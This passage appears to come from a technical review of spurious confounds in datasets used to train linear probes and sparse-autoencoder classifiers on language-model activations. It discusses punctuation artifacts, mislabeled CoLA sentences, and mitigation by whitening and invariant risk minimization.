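Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found dataset faults they had not planted. One of their 113 datasets contrasted human writing with text by ChatGPT. One autoencoder feature separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts more often ended with a space. This difference in endings was especially harmful because the probes read the last token.

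Kantamneni and colleagues found the same fault with an ordinary logistic-regression probe. When they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, its highest scores were on punctuation. Tabulating the last character of each example would have revealed the fault with even less work and without a model.

In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, an autoencoder feature seemed to detect bad grammar in sentences labelled grammatical. A plain probe's errors included similar sentences. The majority vote of three language models then differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000, whereas people had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check. The models may have made mistakes too, but examples that a probe confidently "misclassifies" are worth rereading.

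Removing suspicious features from a trained probe brought only small gains, as in Fomin's prompt-attack probes. It raised AUROC on altered data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. A larger problem was that some relevant features did not generalize. One feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. A probe can therefore fail on new data even if its training set has no confound.

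### Confounds nobody has named

Feature strength and relative extractability can help predict which of two known features a classifier will follow, but they can't show that a third exists. Planted features are also simpler than most real confounds. Grunenwald and colleagues describe their inserted words as stand-ins for more diffuse differences, such as style. When the feature-strength researchers extended their design from two correlated features to six, probing and fine-tuning agreed less, so strengths measured in pairs may not predict what happens when many weak cues predict the same label.

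A more transferable use of these experiments is to measure how vulnerable the target concept is to confounds. An auditor could confound the concept with each of several common nuisance variables, such as tone, formality and first-person voice, and see which ones the probe follows instead of the concept. If the probe follows most of them, the concept needs unusually well-balanced data, even if the auditor has found no confound in the actual training set.

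Some training methods reduce a probe's reliance on confounds without requiring anyone to identify them first. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, showed that regularized probes favour directions in which activations vary a lot. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance. In one of their simulations, the confound agreed with the label 90% of the time and had five times the target's scale. For this setup, their large-sample formula implies that a whitened probe gives the target about 46 times the confound's weight, after adjusting for scale. But as agreement approaches 100%, the two weights become equal.

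Grunenwald and colleagues used invariant risk minimization, which penalizes a classifier for relying on cues whose relation to the label changes between parts of the training data. They arranged for gender to match profession 99% of the time in one part and 80% in the other. If the parts had been identical, the method could not have detected the shortcut. The method raised average accuracy on the ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%.

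Both methods therefore need some examples in which the confound and the target disagree. In the feature-strength experiments, the number of such examples mattered more than their share of the dataset, but even a large number was not always enough. Adding all the examples of one missing combination, such as English passages with code, corrected the classifier on the other missing combination in 69% of cases, but consistently failed when the confound was much stronger than the target. Drawing both classes from several unrelated sources makes such examples more likely, but an auditor can't count them without knowing what the confound is.
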